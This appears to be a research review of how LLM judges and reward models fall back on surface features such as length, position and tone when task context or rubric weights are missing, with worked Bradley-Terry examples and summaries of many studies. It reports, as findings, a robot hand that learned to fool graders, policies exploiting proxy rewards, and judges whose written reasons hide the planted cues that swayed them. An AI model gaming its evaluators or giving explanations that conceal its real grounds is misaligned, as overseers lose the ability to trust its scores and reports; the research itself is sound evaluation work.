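# Surface biases in AI judges and reward models when context is thin

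## How evaluators score text and when context is thin

Automated evaluation uses one AI model to grade another's output. Both are usually language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues. Many requests, such as those for a travel plan or a letter of condolence, have no answer key because nobody can list every good reply in advance. People can compare replies, but that takes time and money, so developers hand much of the work to evaluators. An evaluator may be a judge, which is a language model given written instructions to rate an answer or choose between answers. Or it may be a reward model, which learns from past choices to give a prompt and an answer a single score. Developers use that score to train other models.

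An evaluator returns a verdict whether or not the task contains enough information to support one. If the task gives no basis for choosing between two answers, the verdict will depend on something else, perhaps length, bullet points, tone or familiar wording. These are surface features, properties of an answer that can change while its content stays the same. Researchers have documented many biases towards them. There is far less evidence on whether these biases get worse when the task description is thin, which needs separate experiments.

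### How a judge reaches a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual forms of LLM judging. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison is better at catching small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-answer grading scales better, though its marks may shift when the judge model changes.

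Their pairwise prompt asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, to write a short explanation, and to end with a letter for the verdict. Nearly the same instruction was still in use in October 2026, when Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave it to judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. The prompt assigns no weights to the six qualities, so when one answer is more accurate and the other more detailed, the judge has to decide how to weigh accuracy against detail. Considering level of detail is also hard to reconcile with ignoring length, because adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

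The same 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues gave the first catalogue of judge biases: position bias (favouring the answer in one slot), verbosity bias (favouring the longer answer) and self-enhancement bias (favouring the judge's own output). It also listed weak marking of mathematics. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Padding a list with reworded copies of its own items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 on 91% of 23 answers, and GPT-4 on 9%. They had too little data to decide whether judges showed self-enhancement bias. These figures no longer describe current judges. In 2026 tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for any of five current judges, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The current judges also tended to mark padding down.

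### How a reward model turns choices into a score

Reward models come from a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer that a person or model preferred.

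The recipe became widely known through OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt and split every ranking into pairs. They took a language model, removed the final layer that produces text, and trained it to output one number instead. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

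P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. A gap r(A) − r(B) of 0 gives A an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The gap equals the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's. Only gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. For each labelled pair, training reduces the loss −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, most strongly where the model had the order wrong.

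The loss doesn't account for why labellers chose an answer. Suppose they choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. On those pairs, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. If the reward model then adds the same amount for length everywhere, longer answers get a bonus even when the two answers aren't equally good, although labellers used length only to break ties.

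Labellers often face such choices, because they too lack context. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that the labellers had not written the prompts and might misread the intent. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the general point that people cannot give informative feedback when they do not see all the relevant information. In their example, graders saw only flat images of a simulated robot hand, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object.

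The same difficulty arises when AI judges replace people as labelers. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes a common variant in which developers train a reward model on a judge's preference labels, so whatever decides the judge's close calls can also influence the reward model. Some reward models also write a critique before they score, so they differ little from judges.

In the last step developers train a policy, the language model whose answers are to earn high scores. In its simplest form, training maximises the average over prompts x and sampled answers y of

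r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The first term is the reward. In the second, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. The average of the logarithm measures how far the policy has drifted, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Developers need the penalty because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy optimized for a proxy without any constraint ends up exploiting the proxy's errors. But the penalty doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so a point earned by a longer answer counts the same as one earned by a better answer. This matters most when many possible answers are equally good in content.

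### Three ways in which context is thin

Context is thin when the task description doesn't determine which answer is better. Sometimes the missing information is about the user. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?" in *Contextualized Evaluations*. An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit one reader but be unacceptable to another who has high blood pressure. They call such questions underspecified queries, which are common in the benchmarks developers use to compare models.

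Sometimes the user's situation is clear enough, but the criteria or their weights are missing. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "How can I get to campus?" One answer offers walking or the bus and compares their cost; the other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric, the written list of criteria for the evaluator to apply, has four entries: names two options, mentions cost, selects one option, uses at most twelve words. The longer answer meets the first two criteria, and the shorter answer meets the last two. With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, it loses by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so a verdict for either answer depends on an unstated assumption about the weights.

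The answers may also be close to equal in quality. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two competent lists of business etiquette norms for Japan, both covering visiting cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-4 judged whichever list came first to be more detailed.

These situations call for different remedies. A line about the user's health can settle the coffee question, and a stated weighting can settle the campus question. For the two etiquette lists, there may be nothing to add, and the right verdict is a tie. All three carry the risk of a surface default, which is a verdict based on surface features because the task doesn't provide enough to decide on.

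### A fixed bias with a varying effect

A small calculation shows how much a surface feature can decide without any change in the evaluator. Suppose that one answer has the better content, its rival has the more attractive surface, and the evaluator follows this rule:

log-odds that the better answer wins = 2.0 × its content advantage − 0.4 × the rival's surface advantage

Let the surface advantage be 1 throughout and let only the content advantage vary.

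| Content advantage | Log-odds | Better answer wins | With the surface term removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 83% | 88% |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| 0 (equal content) | −0.4 | 40% (the plainer answer) | 50% |

The surface weight is 0.4 in every row. When the content advantage is large, the weight has little effect on which answer wins. When the advantage falls below 0.2, where the two terms cancel, the worse answer wins more often than not. The surface feature lowers the better answer's win rate by 5 percentage points in the top row and 10 in the others, so someone who looked only at win rates might conclude that the bias had doubled.

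Position affects real judges in much the same way. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six fairly small models compare 200 school texts that teachers had already ranked for readability, and showed every pair in both orders. In the quarter of pairs with the closest teacher scores, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders 66% of the time, compared with 96% in the quarter with scores furthest apart. For Gemma-3-12B the figures were 57% and 96%. This is expected under the Bradley-Terry formula, because each text in a close pair has nearly even odds of being chosen, so a small bias is enough to change the choice.

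Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a wider set of cues. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and added irrelevant cues such as a claim that most people favour one answer. Across most of the tests, the cues reversed 30% of the verdicts initially given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

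An emotional tone and an invented citation, each added to the better answer, were exceptions to this pattern because they also reversed confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some surface features therefore seem able to overturn a verdict that was not close. The tone result should be read with caution, though, because the two answers in that test were equally correct and differed only in clarity and coherence, and the rewriting may have made the better answer less clear and coherent.

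How much close calls matter depends on how the verdicts are used. Brocai and Becker argue that they matter little for ranking, because random reversals on close pairs average out, and a judge that breaks near-ties by length but gets the clear cases right is much better than one with the opposite profile. This argument works for position, which an experimenter can balance by showing both orders. It works less well for length, because a system that always writes more gains in every close pair. Lukassen and colleagues point out that when the verdict serves as a reward, every reversal counts, and a cue can do harm without causing one. Under several of their cues, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts without changing the verdict.

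### Constant bias or growing bias

The claim that evaluators fall back on surface features when context is thin can therefore describe two kinds of bias. A constant bias has a fixed weight, like the 0.4 in the table, and affects the verdict only when content does not decide it. A growing bias has a weight that rises as context thins. If the weight rose from 0.4 to 1.2 for a vague request, the plainer of two equally good answers would win 23% of the time instead of 40%.

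If an evaluator gives a surface feature constant weight, a developer can estimate that weight once, on any convenient set of tasks, and subtract its effect. But if the weight grows as context thins, a correction fitted to well-specified tasks will be too small for vague ones.

Much of the evidence that people cite for a bias that grows when context is thin fits a constant bias equally well. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, judges gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 86% of mathematics questions but only 36% of humanities questions. Judges may rely more on position when questions are open-ended. It may also be that two answers to a humanities question are usually closer in quality than two answers to a mathematics question, where one may be plainly wrong. Comparing different questions cannot separate these explanations, because the answers change along with the context.

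An experiment can isolate the effect of context on evaluators by keeping the answers the same and varying only what the evaluators know. Malaviya and colleagues include such a design. Models answer a query without any added context. Some evaluators then see only the query and the answers, while others also see follow-up questions with the user's replies ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes."). Any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the added context.

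Added context can reveal that one answer has better content for the user, and surface features will then decide fewer verdicts even if their weight has not changed. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, so that neither has better content in any context. If the longer version wins 60% of the time with a full description of the user and 75% with none, the bias grows as context is removed. If it wins 60% in both cases, the bias is constant. With ordinary pairs, win rates can change because of either content or surface weight, so an experimenter has to estimate the surface weight on the log-odds scale.

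The added context must also contain no information about the feature under test. This is difficult because the details that Malaviya and colleagues list as missing from typical queries include the length, format and tone that the user wants. Once an evaluator knows that the user asked for a summary, for example, brevity is part of what makes the answer good.

For the same reason, a preference for length or structure is not always an error. Lambert contrasts two replies to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" An early language model answers in one sentence, advising regular hours, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The modern reply groups its advice under headings, separates what to do tonight from daily habits, gives short reasons and says when to see a clinician. A reader who wants a plan may well be better off with the modern reply, partly because of its layout and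 partly because it contains more advice. Someone listening to it through a speaker gains nothing from the headings. A preference for length or structure becomes a bias when an evaluator rewards these features more than they help the person who asked. Measuring that excess requires knowing, or holding fixed, who is asking.

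## Adding the missing user context

Malaviya and colleagues compared evaluations made with and without facts about the user. The evaluators were both AI judges and people, and the questions were ones that developers already use to rank models.

### How many queries lack context

The researchers first drew 3,580 queries at random from five benchmarks, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from competing models. GPT-4o labelled the queries by type and could give one query several labels. It labelled 76% as open-ended ("Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?"), 19% as subjective ("Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?"), 18% as incomplete ("What is the best team in the league?") and 2% as ambiguous ("What is a transformer?"). About 27% called for a short, definite answer.

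An open-ended query doesn't always need more context, so 76% overestimates the share that do. In the next step, GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro each classified the queries by whether knowing more about the user would help in answering them, and all three agreed that it would for 1,881 queries, or 53%. Ordinary conversations seem no better specified than benchmarks. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label 500 queries from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT, and found more than 75% underspecified. Both figures are above half, though they use different definitions and rely on labels from models.

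### The same answers with and without a user

Malaviya and colleagues kept the 1,881 queries and wrote the missing context as follow-up questions with possible replies. For someone baking a first pumpkin pie, the questions cover diet, servings and the time available. A model drafted the questions, and the team kept only those that all three models rated important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one reply to each question so that together they described one consistent user. When 251 people checked a sample of 154 queries, they found about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the sets of replies realistic.

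The experiment had three settings. In the usual one, neither the models that wrote the answers nor the evaluators had the context. In the second, only the evaluators had it. In the third, both had it, so the models could tailor their answers to the user.

The answers came from three pairs of models, each pair adjacent in the Chatbot Arena ranking, so many comparisons were likely to be close. Five judges compared every pair of answers, and none judged its own answers. Three people rated each of 100 examples per pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the first model and then by the second, by majority vote. The rest were ties.

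| Pair | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for models and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash | Judges | 39, 53 | 54, 46 | 68, 32 |
| | People | 40, 49 | 41, 51 | 53, 33 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Llama-3.1-405B | Judges | 47, 47 | 45, 55 | 75, 24 |
| | People | 59, 38 | 46, 36 | 56, 24 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Jamba-1.5-Large | Judges | 55, 39 | 47, 53 | 64, 36 |
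| | People | 39, 54 | 37, 50 | 49, 34 |

The cleanest test compares verdicts on the same answers before and after only the evaluators are given context. GPT-4o's share of the AI judges' verdicts rose from 39% to 54%, enough to overtake Gemini. Part of the gain came from a drop in ties, from 8% of verdicts to 0.3%, but GPT-4o's share of the decided comparisons also rose, from 42% to 54%. Among human evaluators, its share barely moved, from 40% to 41%.

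The human figures are uncertain because each is based on fewer than 100 examples. The margin of error on that one-point change is about 15 points, so people's preferences could have shifted as much as the judges' did. Even so, the table gives little evidence that context brings judges closer to people. It did so for Gemma and Jamba, where the judges switched to the model that people already preferred. With GPT-4o and Gemini, judges and people preferred the same model until the judges received the context. With Claude and Llama, the judges went from an even split to preferring Llama, while people preferred Claude throughout.

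The larger shift, from 39% to 68% for GPT-4o, came when the models also received the context and wrote new answers. One model may have adapted to the context better than the other, and people's preference for GPT-4o also rose at this step, from 41% to 53%. The 68% therefore reflects the quality of the new answers as well as any change in how the judges decide, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

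Context also made evaluators agree more. Malaviya and colleagues measured the average share of verdicts that matched the majority for each example. For the same answers, adding context raised this share from 64–73% to 75–81% among judges, depending on the pair. Among people it rose from 66–71% to 71–75%, but none of the gains among people was statistically significant. Five judges choosing at random between two answers would average 69% on this measure, and three people would average 75%. Allowing ties lowers both figures by a few points, but the judges' agreement without context was still not far from chance.

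### What the stated reasons can show

To learn whether the judges had been relying on surface features, which win rates and agreement don't reveal, Malaviya and colleagues examined the short justifications that all evaluators wrote. They used GPT-4o to sort these into surface-level reasons (such as clarity, conciseness, formatting, tone and length) and content-level reasons (such as relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail and adherence to the context). When evaluators had the context, the share of surface-level reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

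Some of that fall follows from the set-up. Adherence to the context counts as a content-level reason, and only evaluators with the context can give it. Judges with context were also told to say which parts of it the winning answer had handled better. The context often covers format too, so a judge that preferred a numbered list for its looks could now explain the same verdict by saying that the user had asked for steps. GPT-4o would probably count that reason as content.

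The method also assumes that a judge's explanation gives the real reason for its verdict. The judges gave their verdicts before their justifications, so the justifications could not have guided the verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested the assumption with a cue they controlled. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and added a sentence about the origin of each text. For example, one answer might be labelled "written recently (in 2025)" and the other dated to 1950. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

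On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. Gemini-2.5-Flash shifted by 16 points. On the stories, swapping the author labels "human" and "LLM" shifted Gemini's choices by 22 points. Neither judge mentioned a label in any justification, and both wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. The prompt for the factual questions had asked them to consider correctness and clarity, which may partly explain why they didn't mention the labels but can't explain why their verdicts shifted.

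*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges still almost never mentioned the labels, but on factual questions Gemma-3-27B referred to the dates in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3-235B in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, respectively. On stories, Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen3 did so 5% of the time, though the shifts were nearly as large. So an explanation that names the cue doesn't show that the judge ignored it.

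In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) attached true source labels, false ones or meaningless badges to summaries without changing the text, and found that judges substantially adjusted their explanations to suit the labels. The effect shrank markedly when judges had to write notes with quoted evidence before scoring and could not edit those notes.

These experiments show that stated reasons are a poor measure of what decides a verdict. They tested planted labels, not length or formatting, so they don't show that the judges used by Malaviya and colleagues hid a preference for either. The fall of 5 to 7 points is a change in the reasons evaluators gave, and what decided their verdicts may have changed more, less or not at all. Measuring that change would require counterfactual pairs.

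The planted labels also don't have a consistently larger effect where standards are looser. In *The Silent Judge*, swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels shifted GPT-4o's judgments by 4 points on factual questions and 16 on stories, as one would expect if vague criteria leave more room for irrelevant cues. But the date labels shifted them by 30 points on factual questions and 16 on stories.

### A checklist in place of a default

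The judges' instructions changed along with the context. Malaviya and colleagues asked judges without context only which response was better. They told judges with context to check whether each response took account of every follow-up reply, and then to choose the one that "incorporates more of the constraints". Human judges with context also had to mark each requirement as met or unmet before giving an overall preference. The experiment therefore compares judges who have no context with judges who have both context and a checklist.

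A checklist would explain several of the results. Evaluators who count the same nine items will agree more often, whether or not the count reflects what the user needs. When two answers met different numbers of requirements, agreement was about 80%. Ties almost disappeared among judges, because one answer nearly always meets some requirement a little better. Among people, ties became more common for two of the three pairs when only the evaluators had context. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see less need to choose when both answers suit the user well enough, while judges' explicit checks magnify small differences.

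When a user with high blood pressure asks about coffee, a good evaluator should check the answer against the medical facts. But the list of context items has no weights, so in a simple count, addressing blood pressure may matter no more than matching the user's preferred tone. Many rubrics have the same gap. A judge could stop favoring polished answers and start mechanically favoring answers that visibly address the listed items.

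Later work suggests that judges do reward visible signs of tailoring. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), several open-weight judges scored answers higher when they explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, while people scored answers with and without such mentions almost the same. Users may find these mentions robotic or intrusive. The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most as judges. GPT-5.4 scored both kinds of answer nearly the same, as people did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked explicit mentions down much more than people did.

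*APM* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Qwen3.5-27B was told to write as if it knew the user well but was given no information about the user. When the judge, gpt-oss-120b, had no user information either, this pretence raised its personalization score by 369%, to nearly 9 out of 10. When the judge had a user profile, the gain was 12.5% with one kind of profile and 120% with another. This is close to a direct test of thin context, since the answers are the same and the surface cue raises the score much more when the judge has no profile. However, it does not show that the weight of the cue itself changed, because a judge without a profile has little except apparent familiarity on which to rate personalization, while one with a profile can also check whether the advice fits the user.

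### Newer judges with more context

Malaviya and colleagues used models from 2024. The nearest counterpart with newer models is *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a specific user described in a profile written by a health or finance professional. The instructions were nearly the same apart from the profile, so this comparison avoids the checklist problem.

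Adding user context lowered the average score from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) for users with several serious vulnerabilities, such as low income combined with chronic illness and isolation. For users with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed level or rose slightly. The study used a single judge and did not check its scores against those of human experts, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. It also measured safety, not how length or style affected the judge's scores.

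Other studies find newer judges much less responsive to added context. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, short explanations of slang or events needed to tell whether a request was safe. On requests in four languages other than English, judges kept the same verdict more than 70% of the time. Keeping a verdict is not a mistake if it was already right, and many judges probably knew the terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often when the request contained rare words, and the explanations improved accuracy on English requests about recent events.

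Changing the policy had less effect. When Alloula and colleagues redefined what counted as unsafe, judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the non-English requests, although more than 15% should have changed under the new definitions. Judges were over twice as responsive when the same definitions were labeled "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". They had evidently understood the definitions, but the word "safe" brought in a standard from training that the written policy did not replace. When context is thin, a judge may therefore be applying a learned standard instead of reacting to surface features such as length or formatting, and we cannot tell which from a win rate alone.

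A judge may also have the right information and still use it badly. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 long conversations in which a user states preferences, changes some of them and then makes a new request. Each conversation ends with two possible responses, one of which misuses the user's history, for example by following a preference the user has since dropped. The two responses are alike in style, completeness and level of detail, so surface features should have little influence. Each judge received the full history with one response at a time and had to classify the response as using that history properly, too little or too much.

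People recognised 94.4% of the responses that neglected a relevant preference, while the best judge recognised 63.9%. Judges often noticed a problem but described a response that ignored the user's wishes as one that followed them too closely. Marking the relevant passages in the history helped only slightly, so judges had more trouble deciding how much the facts should count than finding them.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four judges could predict which outputs real users of a research assistant would like. The judges had the same papers and highlights as the users, plus worked examples, but did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Adding context can change a judge's verdicts, as it did with o3, but it does not ensure that the judge weighs that context as the user would.

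### The user that models assume

Without a description of the user, a model still has to write its answer for someone. It could ask who the user is or state its assumptions. If it does neither, its choice of vocabulary, prices and examples implies a default user.

Malaviya and colleagues tried to identify that user. For each user attribute, they selected up to 1,000 queries where it matters and had GPT-4o answer them without context. Gemini-1.5-Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different people, such as beginners and experts, or people on low and high incomes. The answers suited people with a basic grasp of the topic better than experts. They were most relevant to people in Western cultural settings, people on middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults.

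The finding about income has the weakest support. When people rated a sample of the answers, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income. Gemini's ratings may also reflect its own assumptions about what poorer users need.

Evaluators also make assumptions about the user. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, the judge without a profile gave scores that fitted a person of low or moderate vulnerability, and so overrated the safety of the same advice for more vulnerable people. To test whether users could close this gap by describing themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to the questions and had the models answer again. The gap did not fully close, whether the facts were those users said they would mention or those professionals considered most relevant to safety.

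### Reward models that take context into account

Reward models have the same difficulty in a more lasting form, because training builds the labellers' assumptions into the score. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose splitting the task in two: decide which context applies, then score the answers for that context. If z stands for a possible context, the value of answer y to prompt x is an average over contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

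u(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) × u((x, z), y)

One of their examples is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A draws on nutrition and history, and answer B on sales and supply chains. A student in a nutrition class would want A, and a student preparing for a business competition would want B. Suppose 60% of the people who send this prompt are nutrition students, for whom A scores 2 points higher, and for the rest B scores 2 points higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each group prefers its own answer 88% of the time. In the pooled labels, A wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a slight preference for A that describes neither group. With an even split it would learn no preference, and a small bonus for length would decide which answer scored higher.

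Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the error. Let Δ(c) be the true difference in value between two answers in the real context c, let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of that difference, and let ĉ be the context that the model assumes. Then

error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The part with ĉ is the error from assuming the wrong user, and it disappears once the model has the right context. The other part is the error the model makes even with that context, which may include surface bias.

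A dataset built to measure how well models score answers in a given context includes every pair of answers twice, with contexts that reverse the preferred answer. The context is a sentence stating what matters in one version of the dataset and a short account of the user's situation in the other. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the more than 20,000 examples under instructions to avoid superficial criteria such as "level of detail". People checked 100 samples from each version and agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

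Without context, every model scored close to 50% because of how the test is designed. A model that always chose the longer answer would also be right half the time, so this result can't show whether the models have surface biases. A stated criterion raised accuracy to 88% for the reward model UltraRM and 90% for GPT-4 Turbo. Given only the user's situation, they scored 77% and 75%, so both did worse when they had to infer what the user would value. After fine-tuning on the dataset, a small reward model scored 98% with a stated criterion and 96% with only the user's situation. Fine-tuning also raised its score from 68% to 79% on a similar test built by other researchers.

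Models had more trouble when the context went against their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to rate poor responses higher. A model that followed it would disagree with the original human choices most of the time. UltraRM still agreed with them in 72% of cases, compared with 77% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72% to 39%, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 77% to 52%. The request is artificial, since few users want bad answers, but it shows that a reward model can receive a clear statement of what the user wants and still give almost the same scores.

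The same work shows that a built-in default can serve some users badly. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test pairs again from the viewpoints of five invented people. With no profile, the fine-tuned model agreed with one of them 78% of the time and with another only 31%, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from a model with no leanings. Giving the model each person's profile raised agreement to 92% and 82%. A profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of a person's earlier choices did nearly as well, which suggests that a system could recover much of the missing context without asking the user for it.

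Accuracy alone does not show that a model is using the profile, because the model's defaults may happen to suit the user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter test for models that learn from a user's past choices. The test reverses those choices, keeps the new prompt and both answers the same, and counts how often the model's prediction also reverses. A model that relies only on surface features of the answers would predict the same winner both times.

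Reward models may also use some kinds of context more readily than others. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested models on pairs of responses for which the right context fully determines the better one. Information about a user's values or preferred style improved accuracy by about 12%, but no model got above 75% even with full information. Judges gained more from knowing the user's values, while reward models that output a score directly did better on style preferences. For these reward models, adding context may change which style scores higher more than it reduces the effect of style.

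## Rubrics that leave the winner open

A judge can have all the relevant information about the user and still lack a way to weigh one quality of an answer against another. The rubric for the question about getting to campus doesn't specify how to weight its four criteria. Each answer passes two of them, so either can win depending on the weights.

Pan and colleagues built a set of tests called TradeoffBench to look for silent value completion in judges given rubrics like this. In silent value completion, a judge names a winner without stating the extra premise that the verdict needs. The term describes only what the judge writes, not its internal reasoning.

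### When a rubric supports a verdict

For two answers A and B, let x_k be +1 if criterion k favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if they do equally well. Let w be a set of weights that add up to 1, and let W contain every set of weights that the rubric permits. The weighted gap between the answers is Σ_k w_k x_k. Across all permitted weights, it lies in the interval

[ min over w in W of Σ_k w_k x_k , max over w in W of Σ_k w_k x_k ]

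A verdict has specification support if every permitted weighting favours it, which means the whole interval is above zero for A or below zero for B. In the campus example, with the longer answer as A, the criterion scores are (+1, +1, −1, −1). The gap runs from −0.40 to +0.40 between the two sets of weights given earlier, so neither verdict has specification support.

The user could determine the winner without giving exact weights, for example by requiring the two items about information (names two options, mentions cost) to carry at least 60% of the total weight. The longer answer would then win by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 under every allowed weighting.

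If a rubric requires only that each criterion count for something, it favors an answer that is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. This is the strict Pareto rule. When each answer is better on some criterion, the two are in conflict, and the rule doesn't pick a winner.

### Exact scores and an instruction to defer

A judge might pick an unsupported winner because it misread the answers, so Pan and colleagues withheld the answers to rule this out. They began with 700 small tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger, and generated four answers to each. The five pass-or-fail criteria were a correct result, two required supporting facts, the right format, a word limit and a required word. Pairing the answers to each task gave 4,200 pairs. One answer dominated in 2,566 pairs, the two were equal in 289, and 1,345 were conflicts.

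In the main test, judges saw only five entries, each marking a criterion as favouring A, B or neither. They did not see the question, the answers or the names of the criteria. Their instructions were to reply "underdetermined" whenever criteria conflicted, and not to infer weights or priorities or go by the majority.

The researchers tested six open-weight models without reasoning, the working that many current models write out before they answer. All six were right on every dominated pair and every equal pair, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. The researchers then swapped A and B and reran the test. The table shows how many of the 1,345 conflicts had each result.

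| Model | Picked a winner in the original order | Same answer won in both orders | First-shown answer won in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 176 | 766 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 72 | 78 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 165 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 62 | 11 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 102 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 0 | 0 |

Across the six models, 577 choices survived the exchange, about a quarter of the winners picked in the original order. All 577 went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria, although the instructions had forbidden deciding that way. These choices are not independent, because several models often made the same choice on the same pair.

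In 518 of the conflicts, each answer was ahead on the same number of criteria, so counting criteria could not settle which was better. No model chose the same answer in both orders for any of these. Mistral and EXAONE always deferred, and whenever the other four picked a winner, they picked the answer shown first. On the remaining conflicts, Mistral picked a winner only when the answer ahead on more criteria was also shown first.

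Position had no effect on the dominated pairs, which every model judged correctly in both orders. Either a constant bias or a growing one could produce this pattern.

The instruction to defer prevented many picks that judges would otherwise have made. For 849 of the conflicts, Pan and colleagues also showed the same models the full answers and asked which was better overall, allowing ties. Every model named a winner at least 96% of the time. In a separate batch with this ordinary instruction, swapping the answers changed 22% to 65% of choices, depending on the model. Listing the criteria in reverse order changed 8% to 17%.

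### What reasoning changes

Reasoning removed almost all of the violations. Three models judged every possible combination of five entries, with and without reasoning. With reasoning off, they named a winner in 21% of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, compared with two judgments when it was on. In one of those two, Qwen3-8B missed an entry, and in the other, EXAONE identified a four-to-one conflict but still gave the win to the majority.

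The notation also made a large difference when Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning. The model picked a winner in 79% of conflicts written as labels, 28% of those written as +1, 0 and −1, and 8% of those written as a table.

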